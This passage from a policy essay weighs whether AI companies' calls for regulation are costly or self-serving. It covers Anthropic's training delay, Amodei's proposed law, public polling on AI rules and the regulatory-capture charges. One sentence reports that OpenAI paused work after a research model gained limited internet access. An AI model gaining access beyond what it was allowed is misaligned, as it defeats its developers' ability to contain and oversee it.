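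In the second essay, published on 30 November, Amodei outlined a law that would require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators. The government could also block the release of a dangerous model and its use inside the company. Developers would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to build better ones. In 2024 Anthropic had objected to enforcement before any harm occurred, so Amodei had moved towards government approval, while Altman had moved away from it.

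He also announced that Anthropic had delayed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment (how reliably a model does what its developers intend). He wrote that no incident had prompted the delay. As an experiment, Anthropic would also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making models more capable. It paused general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved.

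Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). If the typical gap is three months, six weeks is nearly half of it. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, though he thought his model slightly underestimated the effect. Other research at Anthropic continues, so a run that starts in January can use what the company learns in the meantime. Under the same model, the 14-day wait would postpone full automation of AI research by about two weeks if Anthropic kept to it throughout.

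Lifland's estimate concerns the benefit to everyone else, while Amodei's concerns Anthropic's place in the race. A company can lose six weeks of sales without making the world much safer, but if the research barely slows, Anthropic's loss is probably smaller than that. Evaluators inside the company could check whether the run was ready to start in November, but outsiders can't.

OpenAI also paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026, after a research model gained limited internet access, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). That pause is weaker evidence of public spirit, because a self-serving company would stop to contain a breach too. Altman postponed OpenAI's stock market listing until the company could "make confident safety decisions". However, it was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at the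 time, so it was not giving up fundraising.

According to Basu, Anthropic warned investors in a leaked prospectus that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Such a warning looks like an argument against the company's own interest when it appears in an essay, but in a prospectus it also protects the company, because shareholders find it harder to sue over a danger they were told about.

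### Sorting the acts by cost

| Act | Kind of cost | What is disputed or hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Altman's licence proposal, 2023 | Nothing | Whether OpenAI would have backed a bill with those terms |
| The Paris Call | Nothing, or nearly | When a signatory will consider testing appropriate |
| The White House accord | A commitment that is cheap to break | What the auditors will see |
| Anthropic's pledge to pause, 2023–2026 | A commitment meant to be costly to break | Whether dropping it cost anything beyond criticism |
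| Anthropic's embedded evaluators | A commitment that is probably costly to break | How much they can see and report |
| Anthropic's $20 million donation | Money already spent | Little, though the sum was small for Anthropic |
| Anthropic's training delay | Time already spent | Whether the run was ready, and how much ground it lost |
| Anthropic's support for SB 53 | A rule that binds rivals equally | How much rivals would have done without it |
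| Amodei's proposed law | Nothing yet; if passed, a rule that binds rivals equally | Whether Anthropic would defend the costly clauses in Congress |

The last two rows are the hardest to interpret. Amodei wrote in his first essay that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". A company near the front of the race could want such a rule simply to keep its place. But if careful development costs extra, a sincere company may be unable to afford it alone, and would want the same rule for the same reason. Both kinds of company would make this request about equally often, so by the earlier arithmetic, the request alone should barely change anyone's estimate of Anthropic's motives. Anthropic's behavior while no rule binds its rivals is better evidence. Mowshowitz thinks the company sometimes accepts a short-term disadvantage to do the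 right thing, sometimes doesn't, and is sometimes forced into its choice in ways outsiders can't easily see.

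## How the public, politicians and critics read AI companies' calls

On 18 and 19 June 2026 the polling firm Verasight asked 1,690 American adults why they thought AI companies call for regulation (*June 2026 AI Survey*, 2026). Respondents read that "AI companies have proposed regulations for the AI industry" and picked the statement that best reflected their view of these proposals. They could answer that the proposals were "primarily designed to protect the public" and the companies were "genuinely trying to prevent harm from AI", or that the proposals mainly served the companies by producing rules that help existing firms and keep competitors out. They could also answer that public interest and self-interest played equal parts, or that they were not sure or lacked the information to say.

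| View of the companies' proposals | All adults | 18–29 | 30–49 | 50–64 | 65 and over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainly benefit the companies | 43% | 53% | 43% | 39% | 39% |
| Mainly protect the public | 9% | 10% | 9% | 9% | 8% |
| Both equally | 15% | 12% | 16% | 15% | 14% |
| Not sure | 33% | 24% | 32% | 37% | 38% |

Among the two-thirds who had a view, 64% thought the proposals mainly benefited the companies and 14% thought they mainly protected the public. Adults under 30 were the most suspicious. Fewer of them were unsure, and 71% of those with a view thought the proposals mainly benefited the companies, compared with 62% to 64% in the older groups. They were also the least likely to say they never use AI, so greater familiarity with AI did not go with greater trust in the companies' proposals.

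### What the question measured

Verasight named no company and described no proposal, so people who had never heard of one could still answer from their general opinion of technology companies, and many probably did. When Verasight asked whom people trusted to judge the safety of a model that Anthropic and the government were then arguing about, 56% said they did not know enough to have an opinion.

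The answer that 43% chose combines a self-interested motive with one method, raising rivals' costs. Any respondents who thought the companies wanted good publicity, protection from lawsuits, or a mild law to forestall a strict one had no exact match among the four statements, and probably picked company benefit as the nearest. The 43% is therefore a fair measure of how many people thought the companies self-serving, but it overstates how many believed they were trying to block competition.

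The statement on the companies' side was also hard to accept, since it required respondents to believe that the companies were "genuinely" trying to prevent harm. Verasight did not ask whether the proposals would work, which can be true whatever the companies' motives. The antifreeze makers who wanted liability protection along with a bitter additive were acting in their own interest, but the additive would still have kept children from drinking antifreeze.

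Verasight's own summaries describe the question loosely. *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026) presents the result as distrust of companies' attempts to "self-regulate", and *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) refers to "industry-drafted regulations". Respondents had read about neither. A company that asks for a law is not regulating itself, and it can propose a law without drafting it. Readers who know the 43% only from these summaries could mistake it for a rejection of voluntary promises, which is a different and less surprising finding.

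Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported on 16 July that the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind (Google's AI laboratory) had each published a detailed proposal in the previous five weeks. Few of Verasight's respondents could have been judging all three, because they answered about a week into that period.

In the same questionnaire, Verasight used a better method to test how a proposer affects support for a proposal. It asked about Senator Bernie Sanders's bill to make AI companies transfer half their stock to a publicly owned fund, naming Sanders to a random half of respondents and telling the rest only that "a Senator" had proposed it. Support was 64% with the name and 69% without it, a gap that could be due to chance. Among Republicans, it was 48% with the name and 59% without. Verasight could have measured whether people like a safety rule less when an AI company asks for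 it by attributing the rule to Anthropic for half the sample.

### Distrust of the companies, support for the rules

Just before asking about motives, Verasight asked about three possible laws. Support was 89% for making companies publish the results of safety tests on their most powerful systems, 89% for requiring independent review before deployment, and 81% for giving the federal government power to block a risky system. Dario Amodei of Anthropic has asked for versions of all three.

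Many of the people who support these rules must also distrust the companies' motives. If 89% of American adults want independent review and 43% think the companies' proposals mainly serve the companies, at least 32% must hold both views, because the two figures add up to 132%. The consumer campaigners of 2007 similarly distrusted industry's proposals while wanting tougher safety rules.

Democrats and Republicans differed little on the rules. Among Democrats, 91% supported independent review and 83% supported the blocking power, compared with 87% and 80% of Republicans. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a survey of 1,007 likely voters taken a week earlier, also found that majorities in both parties preferred mandatory safety standards to a deregulatory approach, and that 86% of respondents wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems.

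These figures probably exaggerate how settled the support is. Verasight mentioned no costs, gave no opposing argument and offered no "not sure" answer on the three laws. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) includes a 2025 survey across all 50 states that offered that option, and more than a third of respondents chose it. In that survey, 41% thought federal regulation of AI would not go far enough and 27% thought it would go too far. People who wanted more regulation outnumbered those who feared too much in every state, but they were not a majority of the country.

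Dislike of the companies can't fully explain the demand for rules. In August 2025, 50% of Americans wanted AI much more regulated and 21% somewhat more, according to YouGov's *Industry regulation* (2025). The 50% figure was the highest among 42 industries, ahead of pornography (44%), firearms (43%), cryptocurrency (38%) and tobacco (35%). By March 2026, the share wanting much more regulation of AI had risen to 59%, according to YouGov. Only 512 people answered the AI question in 2025, so part of the rise may be due to chance.

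Yet Americans think far worse of tobacco companies than of AI companies. In a Verasight survey, 75% said tobacco companies do more harm than good, against 51% for social media companies and 37% for AI companies. The likeliest reason Americans want new rules on AI more than on tobacco is that tobacco already has many. A company that calls for AI regulation is therefore asking for something the public already wants, and its own unpopularity need not make the rule unpopular.

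### Who should judge what is safe

Verasight asked respondents a general question about who should have the final say when the government and AI companies disagree about safety, and 49% chose the government, 15% chose the companies, and 35% were not sure. In the dispute over Anthropic's model, 30% trusted the government more and 14% trusted Anthropic more. Among Republicans, the figures were 38% and 9%. The second question named one company and set it against a Republican administration, so party loyalty probably explains part of that gap.

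These answers show only that people trust the government more than the companies, because respondents were offered just those two choices. Asked about each separately, Americans have little faith in either. In a February 2026 survey covered in Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), 59% had little or no confidence in American companies to develop AI responsibly, and 67% had little or none in the government to regulate it (The Next Web, 2026). The AI Index also cites a 2025 Ipsos poll in which 31% of Americans trusted their government to regulate AI responsibly, the lowest figure of any country polled, compared with an average of 54% across the countries.

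Confidence in the government also depends on who runs it. A chart in Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) shows that Democrats have overtaken Republicans in doubting that the government can regulate AI effectively. Most answers about trusting "the government" with AI partly reflect opinions of President Trump, so they are an unreliable guide to what people will think of a regulator after the next election.

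For *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed*, a RAND study, Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle (2026) surveyed 2,000 adults in March and April 2025. On a ten-point scale, 78% rated the importance of monitoring the most capable AI systems at six or higher, and 48% gave it a ten. Respondents then chose whom they would trust most to manage and operate such systems. The most common answer was "None of the above". Among those who picked one of the arrangements offered, more than half chose a multinational or public-private partnership over private firms, a government or no oversight. The more importance people gave to monitoring, the less likely they were to choose private firms.

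That preference may help a proposal by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, for a standards body like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American brokers. According to Fortune (2026), the leading AI laboratories would fund the body, its board would include independent technical experts and people from the open-source community, and it would test the most powerful models alongside government agencies. It would also set the benchmarks that decide which models count as "frontier", and so which companies face testing. This is roughly a public-private partnership, but RAND's respondents chose among types of organisation without being told who would fund them. Trust in the Foundation for a Smoke-Free World fell when Britons learned that Philip Morris International had funded it, and a body funded by the laboratories could have the same problem.

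AI companies that want a national law can also point to *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026), a survey from early that year by the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center. It found that 52% wanted the federal government to take the lead on regulating AI, while 15% preferred the states. But the federal government can lead without stopping states from going further, and Annenberg did not ask about federal preemption, which is what the companies and the states are fighting over.

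### Old distrust or a reaction to the calls?

Americans distrusted technology executives on AI well before most of these calls. A YouGov poll for the AI Policy Institute in August 2023, listed in a collection by the campaign group Public Citizen, found that 82% of voters did not trust such executives to regulate themselves and 56% would support a federal agency to regulate AI, roughly what Sam Altman had asked the Senate for three months earlier. The poll came after his testimony, so it is not a true baseline, but a single hearing can hardly have produced distrust on that scale. Facebook and its competitors had already contributed a lot to it.

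The closest thing to a before-and-after measurement comes from the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Annenberg interviewed the same 1,241 people twice, in February and March 2026 and again between 16 June and 19 July, almost exactly when the three chief executives were publishing their proposals. In the full samples, the share who thought the government had done too little to regulate AI went from 65% to 68%, within the margin of error. Comparing the answers of the people interviewed twice gives a rise of 3.4 points, just short of statistical significance.

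Among the same people, opposition to new data centres in their own area rose from 49% to 61%, so the survey could detect a real shift in opinion. It found no such shift in support for AI rules, despite frequent calls for regulation. The calls may still have had a small effect, or raised support for rules while some other event lowered it, since Washington was restricting new models during the same weeks. Annenberg did not ask whether people trusted the companies.

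Among these pollsters, only Verasight asked people to judge the calls themselves, in its question about motives. Pew's figures on confidence in companies, YouGov's on regulation and the 2023 figure on self-regulation measure what people thought of the industry or wanted from the government. Verasight's 43% can't show that the calls lowered trust, because nobody knows whether most respondents had heard about the proposals, or what they thought of the companies beforehand.

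### The 2023 statement on extinction

Another survey shows what people object to when nobody suggests a motive to them. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of human extinction from AI should be a global priority, like pandemics and nuclear war. Altman, Amodei and Hassabis signed it. The signatories asked for attention rather than a law, so the statement was not quite a call for regulation, but it was the best-known warning the companies' leaders had signed.

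Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* reports that 59% of Americans agreed with the statement and 26% disagreed. The research group then asked a new sample to explain their answers in their own words and sorted the explanations. Of those who disagreed, 36% said other problems mattered more, often citing climate change. Another 23% did not believe AI would cause extinction, and 22% thought it was not a threat yet. Smaller groups thought people would always control AI (9%), stressed its benefits (9%), thought it could not do harm (5%) or attributed the fear to science fiction (3%).

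Rethink Priorities lists no theme about companies' motives, though a few of the quoted comments mention companies in other roles. One person argued that the firms must be able to control what their AI does, because they already filter out illegal and sexual material. Another complained that "tech giants" had never answered for what social media became, and wanted AI handled better.

People had little reason to mention motives, since the sentence they read does not name a company, and some of them may not have known who had signed it. The reasons people give are also not always the ones that moved them. Still, people who explained their views in their own words argued about whether the danger was real, whereas in 2026, when Verasight listed a self-serving motive among the possible answers, it was the most popular choice. The two surveys were three years apart and about different things, so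 the change in wording is only one possible reason for the difference, but it is a good reason not to assume that 43% of Americans think of market entry unprompted.

Some experts objected on much the same grounds as the public. *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023), published the day after the statement, called the signatories "a powerful group of AI technologists" and argued that other AI risks were as important and much more urgent. It also criticized the phrase "risk from AI" for suggesting a machine acting on its own, and so drawing attention away from the harm people do with AI through negligence.

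### The charge of capture

Politicians at first found the calls surprising. At Altman's hearing in May 2023, Senator Dick Durbin, an Illinois Democrat, said he could not recall large companies coming to the Senate to plead for regulation, although tobacco, toy and food companies had all asked Washington for rules during his time in Congress.

Suspicion followed, in two versions that are hard to reconcile. Critics on the left mostly argued that executives talked about extinction to make their products sound powerful, to distract from the harm AI was already doing, and to put off regulation to an unspecified date. Critics on the right have tended to argue that executives spread fear to get regulation soon, because it would burden smaller competitors. If a company fought every bill, that would be consistent with the first accusation but refute the second.

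The most prominent accuser on the right has been David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House's "AI czar". In October 2025 Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark published an essay that described AI as "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine". According to 404 Media, he wanted companies to be open about what they were building and to listen to people's worries. Sacks replied on X that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (Pietsch, 2025) also quotes Sacks's charge that the company was "principally responsible" for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was damaging start-ups.

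Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said that Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman defended Anthropic a week later. Nolan (2025) reported in *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration* that Amodei also rejected the accusation and stressed his agreement with Vice President JD Vance.

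California's SB 53, which Anthropic had just endorsed, counts against Sacks's complaint about start-ups, since its main duties fall on Anthropic and spare nearly every start-up. Anthropic also sells its models to start-ups, so it has a reason not to want them ruined. Sacks had better grounds for his complaint about the states, because Amodei had argued publicly against a ten-year ban on state AI laws. But "principally responsible" is a large exaggeration, because 99 senators voted to remove that ban and state legislators were writing hundreds of AI bills, most of which Anthropic had nothing to do with.

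A weaker form of Sacks's charge against Anthropic still holds, because SB 53 required large competitors to follow practices that Anthropic mostly followed already. That would make the law convenient for Anthropic but not a trap for start-ups. Sacks also had interests of his own, as a professional investor who worked for an administration that wanted to override state laws. An audience that discounts Anthropic's statements about regulation because of the company's interests should discount his in the same way.

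*Is the AI Doomsday Narrative the Product of a Big Tech Conspiracy?*, a late 2024 essay in the newsletter *Obsolete*, disputes the left's version of the claim that talk of extinction serves the industry. It argues that if this were true, many heads of large technology companies would have joined in, and it collects what they had said. Mark Zuckerberg had called fears of an AI takeover "more hysterical" than valid, Jeff Bezos thought them overhyped, and Jensen Huang of Nvidia compared AI to a microwave oven. Elon Musk was the only current leader of a very large technology firm who had said explicitly that AI threatened humanity's existence. Google, OpenAI and Meta had also fought SB 1047, the first serious attempt at binding AI safety rules in the United States.

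This is a good reply to the idea of a conspiracy by the whole industry, but a weaker defence of the companies that do issue warnings, because their interests differ from Nvidia's. Nvidia sells chips to everyone and would lose from anything that slowed construction, and Meta had its freely downloadable models to protect. Self-interest may explain their leaders' calm as much as it explains other companies' warnings.

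Executives' statements from before they had much to sell are better evidence. Altman wrote in February 2015, months before OpenAI existed, that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival. In September 2024, when OpenAI was a large business, he published an essay on the future of AI that did not mention extinction. If he had been using fear to sell AI, he would have talked about the danger more as his company grew. He may have changed his mind about the danger, or realized that warnings make laws more likely.

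Part of the essay's argument is now out of date. It described an industry that wanted to be left alone, but by July 2026 the heads of three leading laboratories had all asked for rules in writing. The Next Web's *Silicon Valley backed Trump to kill AI regulation* (2026) describes a similar change among executives who had donated to Trump's campaign in the hope that he would leave AI alone. They began asking for a formal framework after the government imposed export controls on Anthropic and managed the launch of an OpenAI model itself. These executives were plainly looking after their businesses, but they wanted protection from unpredictable officials rather than from smaller rivals, much as the brokerages of 2018 had wanted clarity about a rule on financial advice, so neither version of the capture charge describes them well.

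### "Not a safe AI company"

Other critics accept that the danger is real but accuse a company of ignoring its own warnings. On 18 November 2026 the Center for AI Safety, which had gathered the signatures of Amodei and his competitors in 2023, published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The statement criticised Anthropic for warning against AI that improves itself while racing to build it first. The organisers counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week. The Next Web ran the headline *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026).

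The signatories ranged from safety researchers to accelerationists, who want AI developed as fast as possible. They included Max Tegmark, a physicist who has campaigned for years to slow AI down, and Steven Pinker, a psychologist who has long doubted that it will destroy humanity. People with such different views probably had different complaints. Both camps could see a mismatch between Anthropic's warnings and its conduct but want opposite remedies. A safety researcher could sign because the company doesn't live up to its warnings, and an accelerationist because it should either believe them and stop, or drop them.

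The statement is clearly a reaction to what one company said and did, unlike the answers to most polls. The organisers cited Anthropic's decision in February to drop its commitment to pause unilaterally, which gave critics a specific broken promise to point to just before the company sold shares to the public. The thousand signatories chose to sign and know far more about AI than most people, so their number doesn't show how many Americans agree. The statement does show that frequent warnings can turn a well-informed audience against a company that keeps building what it warns about.

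Sacks and the statement's organisers both think that Anthropic's warnings don't match its interests, but Sacks would have less to complain about if the company stopped warning, and the organisers would if it stopped racing. A company can hardly satisfy both. Evidence that its fears are sincere would weaken Sacks's case but strengthen the organisers' case.

### What the midterms can show

Political groups funded by the AI industry did poorly in the November 2026 US elections, but the result is weak evidence of how voters saw the companies.

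Anthropic paid to support candidates who favour regulation, while OpenAI's president paid to oppose strict laws. If voters were judging companies at all, they rejected the ones that had spent money against regulation and rewarded one that had asked for it. But few voters can have known who was paying. The crypto industry's advertisements had rarely mentioned crypto, and an AI group has the same reason to talk about something more popular.

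The campaigns that did mention AI mostly focused on other issues. According to the law firm WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), candidates of both parties talked about lost jobs, electricity bills that they blamed on data centres, and children's use of chatbots. That fits the jump in opposition to local data centres that Annenberg had recorded over the summer. The licences, audits and outside evaluators that companies had been asking for are much harder to explain in a leaflet.

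It was also a very good year for Democrats, so any group that had backed many Republicans would have lost races whatever voters thought of AI. People who vote may also differ from the wider public that pollsters survey. Verasight's *What Do American Voters Think About AI Regulation?* (2026), a survey of 2,840 registered voters from that spring, found that voters were more in favour of regulation and more sceptical of AI than non-voters. Supporting rules on AI was therefore a safe position for a candidate, and would have been even if no company had asked for them.
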